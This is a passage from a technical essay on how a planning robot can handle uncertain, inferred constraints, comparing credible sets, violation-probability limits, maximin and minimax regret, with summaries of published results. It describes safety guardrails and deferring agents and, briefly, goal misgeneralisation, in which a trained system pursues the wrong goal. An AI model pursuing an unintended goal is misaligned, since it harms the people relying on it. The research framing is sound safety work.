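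Merging hypotheses that forbid the same things would fix the simplest cases, but it doesn't help when one hypothesis forbids B and another forbids both B and C. The designer could instead add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that forbid a given state and apply the threshold to that total, but a long path can still have a high probability of violating a constraint. If a path crosses 20 squares, each forbidden by a different hypothesis with probability 0.04, every square falls below a threshold of 0.1, but the path has a violation probability of 0.80. Limiting the violation probability of the whole policy avoids both problems.

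### Constraints with continuous parameters

When a constraint has a continuous parameter, such as a speed limit, each exact value usually has probability zero. Designers then have to compare probability densities, and a density depends on how they describe the parameter.

Suppose a robot must obey an unknown speed limit between 1 and 10 km/h, and the posterior probability that the limit is below x is log₁₀ x. The density per km/h is proportional to 1/x, so it is highest at low limits. The highest-density 90% credible set runs from 1 to 7.9 km/h, and the robot can drive no faster than 1 km/h if it must obey every limit in the set.

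Another designer might express the same limit as time per kilometre. The density over that time is highest at short times, which correspond to high speed limits. The 90% set then runs from 1.26 to 10 km/h, so the robot may drive at 1.26 km/h with a violation probability of 0.10. The two designers have the same beliefs and keep within the bound, but they get different policies.

Highest-density sets are popular because they are the smallest sets that hold a given mass, as *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) explains. But converting the smallest set of speeds to times doesn't generally give the smallest set of times. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls this lack of invariance a well-known defect. An absolute density threshold is worse, since even changing units from km/h to metres per second multiplies every density by 3.6.

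*On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) describes an alternative that ranks hypotheses by their posterior density divided by their prior density. A smooth change in how the hypotheses are described doesn't affect this ranking, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. Dividing a hypothesis in two doesn't affect its ratio either if the data favour both halves equally, since each half has half the prior and half the posterior.

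This ratio would be a poor guide for choosing constraints, though. It equals p(D | h) / p(D), so it measures how well a hypothesis explains the data but not how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose the designer adds the hypothesis that every route except D is forbidden, with a prior of one in a million. It explains the trip by D perfectly and has a ratio of about 10.8, compared with 1.5 for h2. It would enter the set first, and the robot would again copy the demonstrator.

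The table shows which rules keep the bound for a chosen δ and which are unaffected by the designer's choice of description.

| Rule | Bound for a chosen δ | Same set or limit after dividing a hypothesis | Same after redescribing a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | no | no | no |
| Mass rule, highest probability or density first | yes | not always | not always |
| Relative threshold | no | no | only for a change of units |
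| Mass rule, highest posterior-to-prior ratio first | yes | yes | yes |
| Direct limit on violation probability | yes | yes | yes |

A direct limit of 0.10 lets the robot drive at 1.26 km/h under either description. Such a limit seems the best of these options when the designer can compute it, but the planner then has to choose which hypotheses to leave unsatisfied as well as which actions to take.

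### Whether the true hypothesis stays in the set

The δ bound applies to a single posterior. A robot that keeps learning will update its posterior many times, and an unlucky run of observations could push the true hypothesis out of the set. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a bound that covers every update at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the argument.

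Let q be the current probability of the true hypothesis and q_j the probability of hypothesis j. Let P_j(z) be the probability that hypothesis j gives to the next observation z, and P*(z) the probability under the true one. Bayes' rule changes 1/q to

Σ_j q_j P_j(z) / (q P*(z))

To average this over the possible observations, we multiply by P*(z) and sum over z. P*(z) cancels, and each P_j(z) sums to at most 1, so the average is at most Σ_j q_j / q = 1/q. Since 1/q is non-negative and its expected value never rises, Ville's inequality gives it at most a 1/K chance of ever reaching K times its starting value. With K = 1/δ, this means the true hypothesis's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior.

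This gives a guarantee for an absolute threshold. If the true hypothesis has prior w and the threshold is α, the hypothesis stays in the set for good with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the delivery robot example, the ban on route B has a prior of 0.13, so if it is the true constraint, a threshold of 0.01 keeps it in the set with probability at least 92%. The ban on route C has a prior of 0.05, so its guarantee is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.1 lowers the guarantee for the ban on B to 23% and removes it for the ban on C. Dividing a hypothesis still weakens the guarantee. If the designer splits the ban on B into two equal halves, each has a prior of 0.065, and the guarantee at a threshold of 0.01 falls from 92% to 85%.

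These figures hold whichever hypothesis is true, whereas the δ bound is an average over the posterior. But they require the true hypothesis to be on the list with a positive prior. They also show that the threshold has to be well below that prior, which the designer doesn't know.

#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the result to build a system that imitates a demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The system keeps a model if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The combined probability never exceeds 1, so this set contains every model that an absolute threshold of α would keep. The set is also never empty.

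The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. For example, suppose one model gives a left turn probability 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.3.

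The theorems assume that the demonstrator's exact policy is in a countable set of models, but not that the environment ever resets or repeats itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely while the true model remains in the set. The second result also requires that the environment and demonstrator don't react to who chose an action. The bound on requests grows as 1/α³, where α is the threshold, so a threshold ten times lower makes the bound at least a thousand times larger.

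They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The simulation used 531,441 possible models of the agent and set α to 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. This is encouraging, but the true model was in the set by construction. The researchers name the need to include the true model as a main weakness, along with the need to set α a few orders of magnitude below a prior that they have no general way to estimate.

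#### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a mass rule for a reward-maximising agent whose hypotheses are models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do considerably better, or when the worst-case value of its best policy is zero.

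Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as some catastrophe that nobody has described to the agent. It assumes that the true world-model μ is in the agent's countable set, that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that the set includes every model within some computational limit. Checking whether E has happened must also fit within a related limit. With probability at least

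1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might. Here μ_E is a copy of μ in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens, and w(μ_E) is its prior.

The proof relies on this pessimistic copy, μ_E. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The true model's probability rarely falls far below its prior, so the copy's rarely does either. As long as the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the copy must be in the set, because the models outside the set have a total probability of at most 1 − β. The agent must then count any action that causes E as worth nothing in the worst case, so it chooses another action or defers.

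The theorem gives little support to the thresholds designers might find natural. If the prior of μ_E is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability of μ. The benefit is limited because μ_E can't become more probable relative to μ until E happens. If μ_E starts out 1% as probable as μ, the agent still needs a β of about 0.9999.

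Still, the theory favours a threshold over full coverage. A rich enough set of models contains, for every action, a model in which that action leads to zero reward forever, so an agent that covered every model would always have to defer to its mentor. With β below 1, the agent gradually stops deferring and eventually matches or outperforms its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, and prove that in the long run the agent picks the better action more than half the time. They give no practical algorithm for powerful agents.

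#### A guardrail over plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail that checks each action against a set of plausible theories. Each theory predicts how likely the action is to cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the highest prediction is above a cap. With hard prohibitions, each prediction is 0 or 1, so an action must satisfy every prohibition in the set.

They use the same set as the imitator and assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is never below the true probability, for any action at any time. The observations may depend on one another and on what the system does.

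A second bound needs no threshold and uses the theory that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory with a higher product must predict at least as much harm as the true one. This requires distinct theories and independent observations from a fixed source, and Bengio and colleagues don't show how many observations it takes.

Both guardrails were tested on a simulated game with ten actions, each with an unknown average reward. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α near zero blocked almost every action, which kept deaths and rewards low. With α near 1, they blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the predicted harm over the whole posterior, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.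 The game had 1,024 possible reward patterns with equal priors, so a 90% guarantee would need an α below about 0.0001, and the guardrail becomes too cautious to be useful as α approaches zero.

For larger values of α, the guardrail's highest prediction was at least the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But most of those successes came from fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

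Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The model μ_E is such a theory when E is harmless, since no observation before E can lower its posterior relative to the true model's. A threshold can remove such a theory only if its prior was low enough.

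## The case for minimising regret instead of guarding against the worst case

A designer can also limit the influence of pessimistic hypotheses by measuring how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each hypothesis, instead of looking only at how badly it does. If every policy does badly under a particular hypothesis, a bad result under it is a poor reason to reject any one of them.

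Let U_h(d) be the payoff of a policy with occupancy measure d when hypothesis h is true, and let V*_h be the highest payoff that any policy can get under h. The policy's regret under h is

V*_h − U_h(d)

Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the set, whereas maximin does not use V*_h and selects the policy with the highest minimum payoff.

### Hypotheses under which every policy does badly

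Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether a river has flooded the streets. If the streets are dry, the main road gives a reward of 10 and the hill road gives 2. If they are flooded, the main road gives 0 and the hill road gives 1. Under maximin, the robot takes the hill road, because the hill road's lowest reward is 1 and the main road's is 0. The robot then gets 8 less if the streets are dry and 1 more if they are flooded.

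If the robot guards against the worst case, the flood determines its choice because every option does badly in a flood, even though the robot can do very little about one. The main road has a regret of 0 when dry and 1 when flooded, and the hill road has a regret of 8 when dry and 0 when flooded, so minimax regret picks the main road. Minimax regret still protects the robot when the robot's choice matters. If driving into the flood lost 20 units, the main road's regret would be 21 and the robot would take the hill road.

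Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1951. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, cite Xu and Mannor (2009) and Regan and Boutilier (2009), who proposed it as a less conservative alternative to planning for the worst case in Markov decision processes where only the costs are uncertain. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, add that a designer can't tell from a low worst-case payoff whether the policy is poor or the situation is hard for every policy.

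If every policy gets the same payoff under some hypothesis, they all have zero regret under it, so the hypothesis has no effect on the choice. An example is a hypothesis that every action is equally harmful. Minimising regret wouldn't help with a hypothesis that wrongly classes one useful action as harmful, because policies that avoid that action still do well under that hypothesis.

Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, objects to maximin on these grounds, warning that a planner may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Minimax regret can do the same. If the river floods on 999 days in 1,000, minimax regret still picks the main road, which yields no reward on those 999 days.

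### When regret and maximin choose the same policy

The flood changes what each road pays. With inferred constraints, often only the constraint is uncertain, and then minimax regret may make no difference.

Suppose the designer knows the reward r and the dynamics, and requires the policy to satisfy every hypothesis in the set C. A policy that does so earns r·d whichever hypothesis is true. Its largest regret is

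max_h (V*_h − r·d) = (max_h V*_h) − r·d

The first term on the right, the best payoff under the most generous hypothesis, is constant because it doesn't depend on the robot's policy. Minimising the largest regret therefore means maximising r·d over the policies that satisfy every hypothesis. Maximin does the same, because the lowest payoff of such a policy is also r·d.

For the robot with four routes, the constant is 10. If the set includes all four hypotheses, only route D satisfies them all, and its regret is 9. If the set leaves out h4, the ban on C, then C has a regret of 5 and D still has 9, so both rules choose C. The proof works for both prohibitions and budgets, with any number of hypotheses, as long as at least one policy satisfies them all.

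A designer who insists on satisfying every constraint in a set can't make the robot less cautious by minimising regret instead of guarding against the worst case. The two rules can differ if the designer penalises the robot for breaking constraints instead of forbidding it, or if the reward or the dynamics are uncertain.

### Putting a price on violations

Suppose the robot loses 10 units of payoff for each violation and must choose a single route. The table gives each route's payoff under each hypothesis, with its regret in brackets.

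| Route | h1 (no ban) | h2 (ban on A) | h3 (ban on B) | h4 (ban on C) | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 0 (8) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | −2 (12) | 8 (2) | −2 | 12 |
| C | 5 (5) | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | −5 (15) | −5 | 15 |
| D | 1 (9) | 1 (7) | 1 (9) | 1 (9) | 1 | 9 |

Maximin picks route D, whose lowest payoff is 1. Minimax regret picks route A, whose largest regret is 8, compared with 9 for D. A robot that switches from maximin to minimax regret therefore gives up the only route that no hypothesis forbids and takes the one most likely to be forbidden, which has a violation probability of 0.30.

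The two rules disagree only when the penalty for a violation, L, is between 9 and 11. Route A's lowest payoff is 10 − L, which falls below D's payoff of 1 when L exceeds 9. A's largest regret is 8 − (10 − L), or L − 2, which rises above D's largest regret of 9 when L exceeds 11. Both rules therefore choose A when L is below 9 and D when it is above 11. They differ in between because regret is measured from the best payoff under each hypothesis, which is 8 under h2 and 10 under the others. If the best payoff were the same under every hypothesis, the two rules would always agree.

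Neither rule uses the posterior. After five trips by route D, the ban on A has a probability of 0.73, yet with a penalty of 10, a robot following minimax regret still takes A. A designer who weighted the payoffs by their probabilities would switch to B, which has an expected payoff of 6.6, against 2.7 for A.

Covering more hypotheses can make a robot that uses minimax regret less cautious. If the set contains only h1 and h2, the robot picks B, with a largest regret of 2. Adding h3 makes it switch to C, with a largest regret of 5. Adding h4 raises C's largest regret to 15, so the robot switches to A. This raises its violation probability from 0.05 to 0.30, all because the designer added a ban with a probability of 0.05. Maximin switches from B to C to D as the set grows.

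The two rules disagree so sharply in this example partly because the robot has to pick one route. Rigter and colleagues, citing Xu and Mannor, note that minimising regret generally requires a randomised policy. If randomising is allowed, a maximin robot takes A, B and C equally often, for an expected payoff of at least 4.33. A minimax-regret robot takes A on 7/15 of trips and B and C on 4/15 each, which lowers its largest regret to 4.53. Their probabilities of violating a constraint on a given trip are 0.17 and 0.19 respectively, so most of the disagreement disappears. Over many trips, though, either robot will almost certainly break the true constraint if there is one.

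### How an unused route can change the choice

Now suppose the city opens a new route, E, with a reward of 9.5. Only h2 permits it. The other three hypotheses forbid it in addition to the routes they already forbade. The penalty for a violation is still 10, and the robot must still pick one route.

Under h2, the best payoff rises from 8 to 9.5, so A's regret there rises from 8 to 9.5. D's largest regret is still 9. E has a payoff of −0.5 and a regret of 10.5 under each of the other hypotheses. Under minimax regret, the robot now switches from A to D because of E, a route it doesn't take. Under maximin, it chooses D with or without E.

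This is called menu dependence, and many people find it hard to accept in a rule for rational choice. Someone who orders fish and then changes to soup on learning that steak is also available seems confused. The result is odder still with inferred constraints, because minimax regret stops choosing route A even though A has become less likely to break a constraint. If the demonstrator could also have taken E, choosing D is evidence that E was off limits, which counts against h2. With the same priors as before, the probability of the ban on A falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

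Defenders of minimax regret can reply that E is relevant even though the robot doesn't take it. If h2 is true, a robot on route A now misses out on 9.5 instead of 8, and someone who cares about missed opportunities should care when those opportunities improve. Defenders can also say that the menu in a planning problem isn't arbitrary, because it consists of everything the robot can do.

The reply works for a real road that the city has just opened. It's less convincing when the menu depends on the designer's modelling choices, such as how many side streets to map or how many speeds to allow. Two designers who model the same city at different levels of detail could get different routes from the same hypotheses and prices. A designer could avoid this by comparing every policy with one fixed policy, such as the demonstrator's. In this example, however, D has a value of 1 under every hypothesis,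 so comparing every route with D gives the same choice as maximin.

### Finding a policy with low regret

If the designer knows the dynamics and the only uncertainty is which actions carry a penalty, the minimax-regret policy is easy to compute. Let c_h assign a cost of 1 to each state-action pair that h forbids. The designer first finds V*_h for each hypothesis separately and then solves the linear program

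minimise t subject to V*_h − (r − L c_h)·d ≤ t for every h in C

where d must also satisfy the usual flow conditions. The solution may be a randomised policy, as it was for the routes.

Uncertain dynamics make this much harder. Rigter and colleagues study problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and both the costs and the dynamics are uncertain. They start by breaking a policy's regret into steps. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. For each action, they define the gap

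gap(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the extra expected cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for the rest of the trip. The regret from a state is then the expected gap of the next action plus the expected regret from the state it leads to:

reg(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [gap(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)]

with zero regret at the goal. Suppose the cheapest trip from the depot costs 6. A robot spends 2 to reach a junction from which the cheapest remaining trip costs 5, so its first gap is 2 + 5 − 6 = 1. It then spends 4 to reach a bridge with a remaining cost of 3, for a gap of 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, and spends 3 to finish, for a gap of 0. The gaps add up to 3. The whole trip cost 9, which is indeed 3 more than the cheapest one. The sum always works out this way, because each remaining cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

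To choose a policy, Rigter and colleagues compute V* in every candidate model and then sweep through the states repeatedly. At each state they pick the action whose gap plus later regret is smallest in the worst model. They claimed that this method exactly minimises the largest regret if the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the others. Rigter later withdrew the claim and described the method as an approximation.

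Such a method can go wrong because V* depends on the whole model, including roads the robot never takes. The remaining costs cancel only if every gap comes from the same model. If the worst model at the depot differs from the worst model at the junction, the gaps may add up to something that isn't the policy's regret in any model.

Letting the worst case change at every step is also too pessimistic when the uncertainties are linked. The same problem would arise with inferred constraints, since a customer who forbids one route doesn't forbid a different one halfway through the trip. To reduce this pessimism, Rigter and colleagues plan in blocks of n steps and keep the model fixed within each block. Larger blocks bring the calculation closer to the true problem, but each block requires a mixed-integer program whose size can grow exponentially with n.

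They tested the method in three settings with linked uncertainties:

- In a medical problem, a planner chose among three treatments each day for a patient whose response was uncertain. They generated 250 such problems.
- In a disaster rescue, an agent crossed a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles were.
- An underwater glider had to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The candidate models came from 12 hourly forecasts of the currents.

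For each problem, they divided a policy's largest regret by that of the worst method tested, so lower scores are better. The table gives average scores for their method with non-randomised blocks and for an earlier method that compares only the immediate costs of actions.

| Setting | Blocks of 1 step | Blocks of 2 steps | Blocks of 3 steps | Earlier method, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.906 |
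| Disaster rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.840 |
| Glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.813 |

Planning for the worst case also generally did worse than the paper's method. The only strong alternative was a program that finds the best policy among those that never randomise and depend only on the current state. It handles linked uncertainties exactly, but it couldn't solve the medical problems within the 600-second limit. The average time for a medical problem also rose with block size, from 5 seconds to 21 and then 78.

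When the researchers evaluated the same policies on 100 new models, the larger blocks still scored best of the three sizes in every setting. The improvement was smaller for the medical problem, from 0.674 to 0.625, and for the glider, from 0.715 to 0.652. These are good results for the algorithm, but every score measures regret, which the algorithm tries to reduce, so they can't show whether a patient would prefer the low-regret treatment.

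One of their shortcuts would be risky with inferred constraints. To save time, they discard every action that isn't part of the best policy in at least one model, and they report that this did little harm in their own tests. On the original four routes with a price of 10, A is best under three hypotheses and B is best under the other, so the shortcut would discard C and D. It can discard cautious routes in this way because they are often best under no hypothesis, even though they are useful for being tolerable under all of them.

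### Why exact solutions are out of reach in general

Engelen and colleagues show that the difficulty with regret extends beyond one algorithm. When uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, a planner can find a single policy's worst-case payoff in polynomial time. Regret compares the payoffs of two policies in the same model, and the worst model for one policy may not be the model in which it falls furthest behind the other.

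They give a small example. An action leads to a goal worth 2 with probability 1 − x and to a detour otherwise, and each step halves the value of later rewards. One policy returns from the detour and tries again, while the other gives up. Both do worst at x = 1, where they earn nothing. The difference between them is

x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. A solver that checked only the extreme values of x would find no advantage in trying again.

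Engelen and colleagues prove that when uncertainties are independent, checking whether a given policy's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard. Finding the randomised policy that minimises the maximum regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. When uncertainties can be linked across states, the same check on a given policy is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables.

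Under standard assumptions in computer science, these results rule out an exact algorithm that is fast on every problem, but many individual problems may still be easy. The results concern uncertain dynamics, which can also make planning with constraints hard. They don't apply to the linear program that penalises constraint violations when the dynamics are known.

### Keeping several policies

Minimax regret gives the robot a single policy to use whichever hypothesis is true. If the robot will learn more once it is working, it could instead keep a few policies and choose among them later. Engelen and colleagues call such a collection an adaptive policy portfolio. Its regret under a given model is how far its best member for that model falls short of the model's optimal policy, and its overall regret is the largest such shortfall across the models.

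Their example is a mechanical actuator with an unknown amount of slip p between 0 and 1. An engineer can set its calibration c to 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is 1/2. If the slip turns out to be 0 or 1, a matching setting would have succeeded with certainty, so the regret is (1/2)² = 1/4. With the three settings 0, 1/2 and 1, the regret is largest when the slip is 1/4 or 3/4, and it is only 1/16. With five evenly spaced settings, the largest regret is 1/64.

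Finding the best portfolio of a given size is at least as hard as finding the best single policy, so the researchers use an approximation. They divide the range of two uncertain parameters into 100 cells and compute the best policy at the centre of each. They then group policies with similar patterns of regret and keep one from each group. They test this on three simulated drone-navigation problems and on climate control in a data centre.

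In the largest drone problem, the average regret was 0.126 with one policy, 0.017 with two and 0.003 with ten. In the data centre problem, it was 14.28, 3.86 and 0.80. Adding the second policy reduced regret the most in every problem. However, the highest possible value was 100 for the drones and 2,080 for the data centre, so even a single policy lost less than 1% of it. The true regret may be higher, because the researchers measured it at only 1,000 sampled settings in each run.

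These figures are for an agent that already knows which policy to use. An agent finds this out by trying the policies and comparing their results, favouring those that could still turn out to be the best. With ten policies in the data centre, the selection method recommended the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, but the policy it recommended was almost as good as the best.

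Trial and error is much less suitable for constraints. On the four original routes with a penalty of 10, a portfolio of A and B has zero regret, since either A or B is the best route under each hypothesis. But the robot can't tell which to use until it knows whether A is forbidden, and trying A may break the ban without the robot finding out. A portfolio would make more sense for a robot that can ask the customer about route A before setting off.

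### Regret as a training objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply minimax regret to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their tasks, a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner have little effect if they are rare. The researchers prove that when such mazes are rare enough, a policy that heads for the corner can be close to optimal in training and do badly later. Training a policy to minimise its largest regret makes those mazes matter even when they are rare, because missing the cheese in any of them produces high regret. If the policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its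 average reward after training is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the mazes.

They also show that maximin can fail here when some mazes offer little reward to any policy, which is the same problem as the flood. If the cheese in one maze is unreachable, the worst payoff stays at zero whatever the mouse learns.

The experiments used three grid-world tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the tests. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the wrong one. With a fixed mix of mazes, the mouse needed that share to be about 10% to learn the right behaviour in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods concentrated training on mazes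 where the mouse's estimated regret was high, and all of them succeeded with a 1% share in the corner task.

Measuring regret accurately requires a good estimate of what the best policy could achieve. The most advanced method, which could also edit mazes to create similar ones, worked well at every positive share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%, when they gave it the true maximum reward for each maze. When it had to estimate the maximum from the best result so far, it did worse in the key task than training on a fixed mix. The mouse rarely scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates of both the maximum and the regret were too low.

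The theorem also depends on the mouse seeing the maze. A mouse that sees the maze can, in principle, act optimally in every maze, so its largest regret can be zero. A robot with inferred constraints can't see which hypothesis is true. For hidden information, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which allows for the regret that no single policy can avoid. For a robot that must pick one of the four routes with a penalty of 10, that unavoidable regret is 8.

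## How the size and shape of the credible set determine caution

Minimax regret ignores the posterior, so a designer who wants to use the posterior can go back to satisfying every constraint in a credible set. But the share of the posterior that the set holds doesn't determine how cautious the robot will be, because many sets hold the same share and can lead to very different policies.

In the four-route example, the rounded posterior probabilities are 0.50 for h1 (no ban), 0.30 for h2 (a ban on A), 0.15 for h3 (a ban on B) and 0.05 for h4 (a ban on C). If the designer requires a set with at least 85% of the posterior, adding hypotheses in order of probability gives {h1, h2, h3}, which holds 95%, and the robot takes route C for a reward of 5. The set {h1, h2, h4} also qualifies, with exactly 85%, and it permits route B, which has a reward of 8.

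Leaving out h3 uses more of the 15% allowance than leaving out h4, but it allows a better route. Choosing hypotheses in order of probability doesn't account for that benefit. The second set is riskier, since B breaks the true constraint with probability 0.15 and C with probability 0.05, but the designer already accepted a 15% risk. A designer who now finds that too high should ask for a 95% credible set, because choosing by probability won't always provide extra safety.

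### Choosing the set and the policy together

If the designer searches every set with at least 1 − δ of the posterior and keeps the one that allows the highest reward, the result is the same as limiting the violation probability to δ directly. Any policy that satisfies every constraint in such a set has a violation probability of at most δ. Conversely, if a policy's violation probability is at most δ, the hypotheses it satisfies form a set with at least 1 − δ of the posterior, so the search includes that policy.

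With a finite list of hypotheses and known dynamics, the designer can write this search as a mixed-integer linear program:

maximise r·d subject to c_h·d ≤ b_h + M z_h for every h, and Σ_h p(h | D) z_h ≤ δ

Here d is the occupancy measure and must satisfy the usual flow conditions. Each z_h is 0 or 1, and M is large enough that setting z_h to 1 switches off the constraint for h. The second condition limits the total probability of the constraints that the program switches off.

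For constraints with continuous parameters, the planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* searches simultaneously for a trajectory and a few boxes in parameter space. The trajectory must be safe under every constraint in the boxes. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true constraint lies in the boxes equals the fraction of the consistent set's volume that they cover. The trajectory may also satisfy others, so it is at least as safe as calculated, though it may not be the optimal plan that meets the limit. Planning took 1.1 seconds for the quadrotor, with seven unknown parameters, and about a minute for the maze, with 30.

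### Gaps between hypotheses

A credible set can consist of separate clusters. For linear costs with a common budget, the empty space between the clusters gives the robot no extra freedom.

Suppose a robot has a budget of 4 per shift. Under one hypothesis, each lawn crossing costs 2 and road crossings are free. Under the other, each road crossing costs 2 and lawn crossings are free. To satisfy both, a robot that makes x lawn crossings and y road crossings must keep 2x ≤ 4 and 2y ≤ 4. Halving both inequalities and adding them gives x + y ≤ 4. So the robot also stays within budget under the hypothesis that every crossing costs 1, even if the posterior gives that hypothesis zero probability.

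The same steps work for any weighted average of the hypotheses in a set C. If the weights w_h are non-negative and add up to 1, then

(Σ_h w_h c_h)·d = Σ_h w_h (c_h·d) ≤ Σ_h w_h b = b

Satisfying every cost vector in C is therefore the same as satisfying every cost vector in its convex hull. This hull consists of weighted averages of the cost vectors, whereas Lindner and colleagues built theirs from the feature counts of demonstrations. If the budgets differ but are all positive, dividing each cost vector by its budget gives them a common budget of 1.

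Dropping hypotheses from the middle of the hull therefore gives the robot no more freedom. Suppose the two extreme hypotheses have a probability of 0.45 each and the one in the middle has 0.10. A 90% credible set can leave out the middle one, but a robot that satisfies both extremes satisfies it too, so the violation probability is zero and the 10% allowance adds no reward. To give the robot more freedom, the designer would have to drop one of the extremes and accept a violation risk of up to 45%.

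The volume of the credible set is a poor measure of caution for the same reason. A set made of two tiny clusters at opposite ends of the cost space restricts the robot as much as a set that also includes everything between them.

This applies to gaps between costs, but not to gaps between places. If an obstacle is in either cell 1 or cell 5, averaging the two hypotheses puts some cost on each of those cells but none on cell 3, so the robot may still pass through cell 3. If a designer instead represents the obstacle by its position and covers every position from 1 to 5, the robot must avoid cell 3 even though neither hypothesis puts the obstacle there.

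### A 95% set that forbids every cell

A set can restrict the robot more than its posterior mass suggests in ways other than averaging. Suppose a robot could save time by crossing one of 20 cells, each with an independent 5% chance of being off limits. Each hypothesis is a list of forbidden cells, so there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million.

The most probable hypothesis is that no cell is off limits, with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 0.358. The 20 hypotheses that forbid exactly one cell come next, each with a probability of 0.019, for a total of 0.377. Together these 21 hypotheses hold 74% of the posterior, so a 95% set built in order of probability must contain all of them. Because each cell is forbidden under one of these hypotheses, the robot has to avoid all 20 cells, even though crossing any one cell carries exactly the 5% risk the designer was willing to accept.

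Another 95% set allows a crossing. The designer picks a cell, say cell 7, and includes every hypothesis that doesn't forbid it. These hypotheses have exactly 95% of the posterior probability because cell 7 is allowed with probability 0.95. The set rules out the other 19 cells but allows cell 7.

The set that leaves a cell open contains 524,288 hypotheses, while the set built in order of probability needs only 699: the first 21, all 190 hypotheses that forbid two cells, and 488 of those that forbid three. A few hypotheses can together rule out every cell if each forbids a different one, so the smallest set with a given mass is not necessarily the least restrictive.

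A more detailed map doesn't help. With 1,000 cells that each have a 0.1% chance of being off limits, the hypotheses with at most one forbidden cell again account for about 74% of the posterior, so a 95% set of the most probable hypotheses includes all of them and still rules out every cell.

A threshold on each cell's own risk would again allow too much, since a path across all 20 cells has a 64% chance of breaking the constraint. Because the cells are independent, a path that crosses k of them is safe with probability 0.95^k, so a 5% limit on the risk of the whole path allows one cell, a 10% limit allows two and a 15% limit allows three.

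### Ellipsoids in many dimensions

When costs vary continuously, a designer may summarise the posterior by a mean cost vector m and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each cost is and how the uncertainties are related. The natural credible set is then an ellipsoid centred on m. Its members are the cost vectors

c = m + Σ^(1/2) u, where the length of u is at most κ

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix square root of Σ, and κ sets the size of the ellipsoid in standard deviations. The cost of a policy with occupancy measure d is

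c·d = m·d + u·(Σ^(1/2) d)

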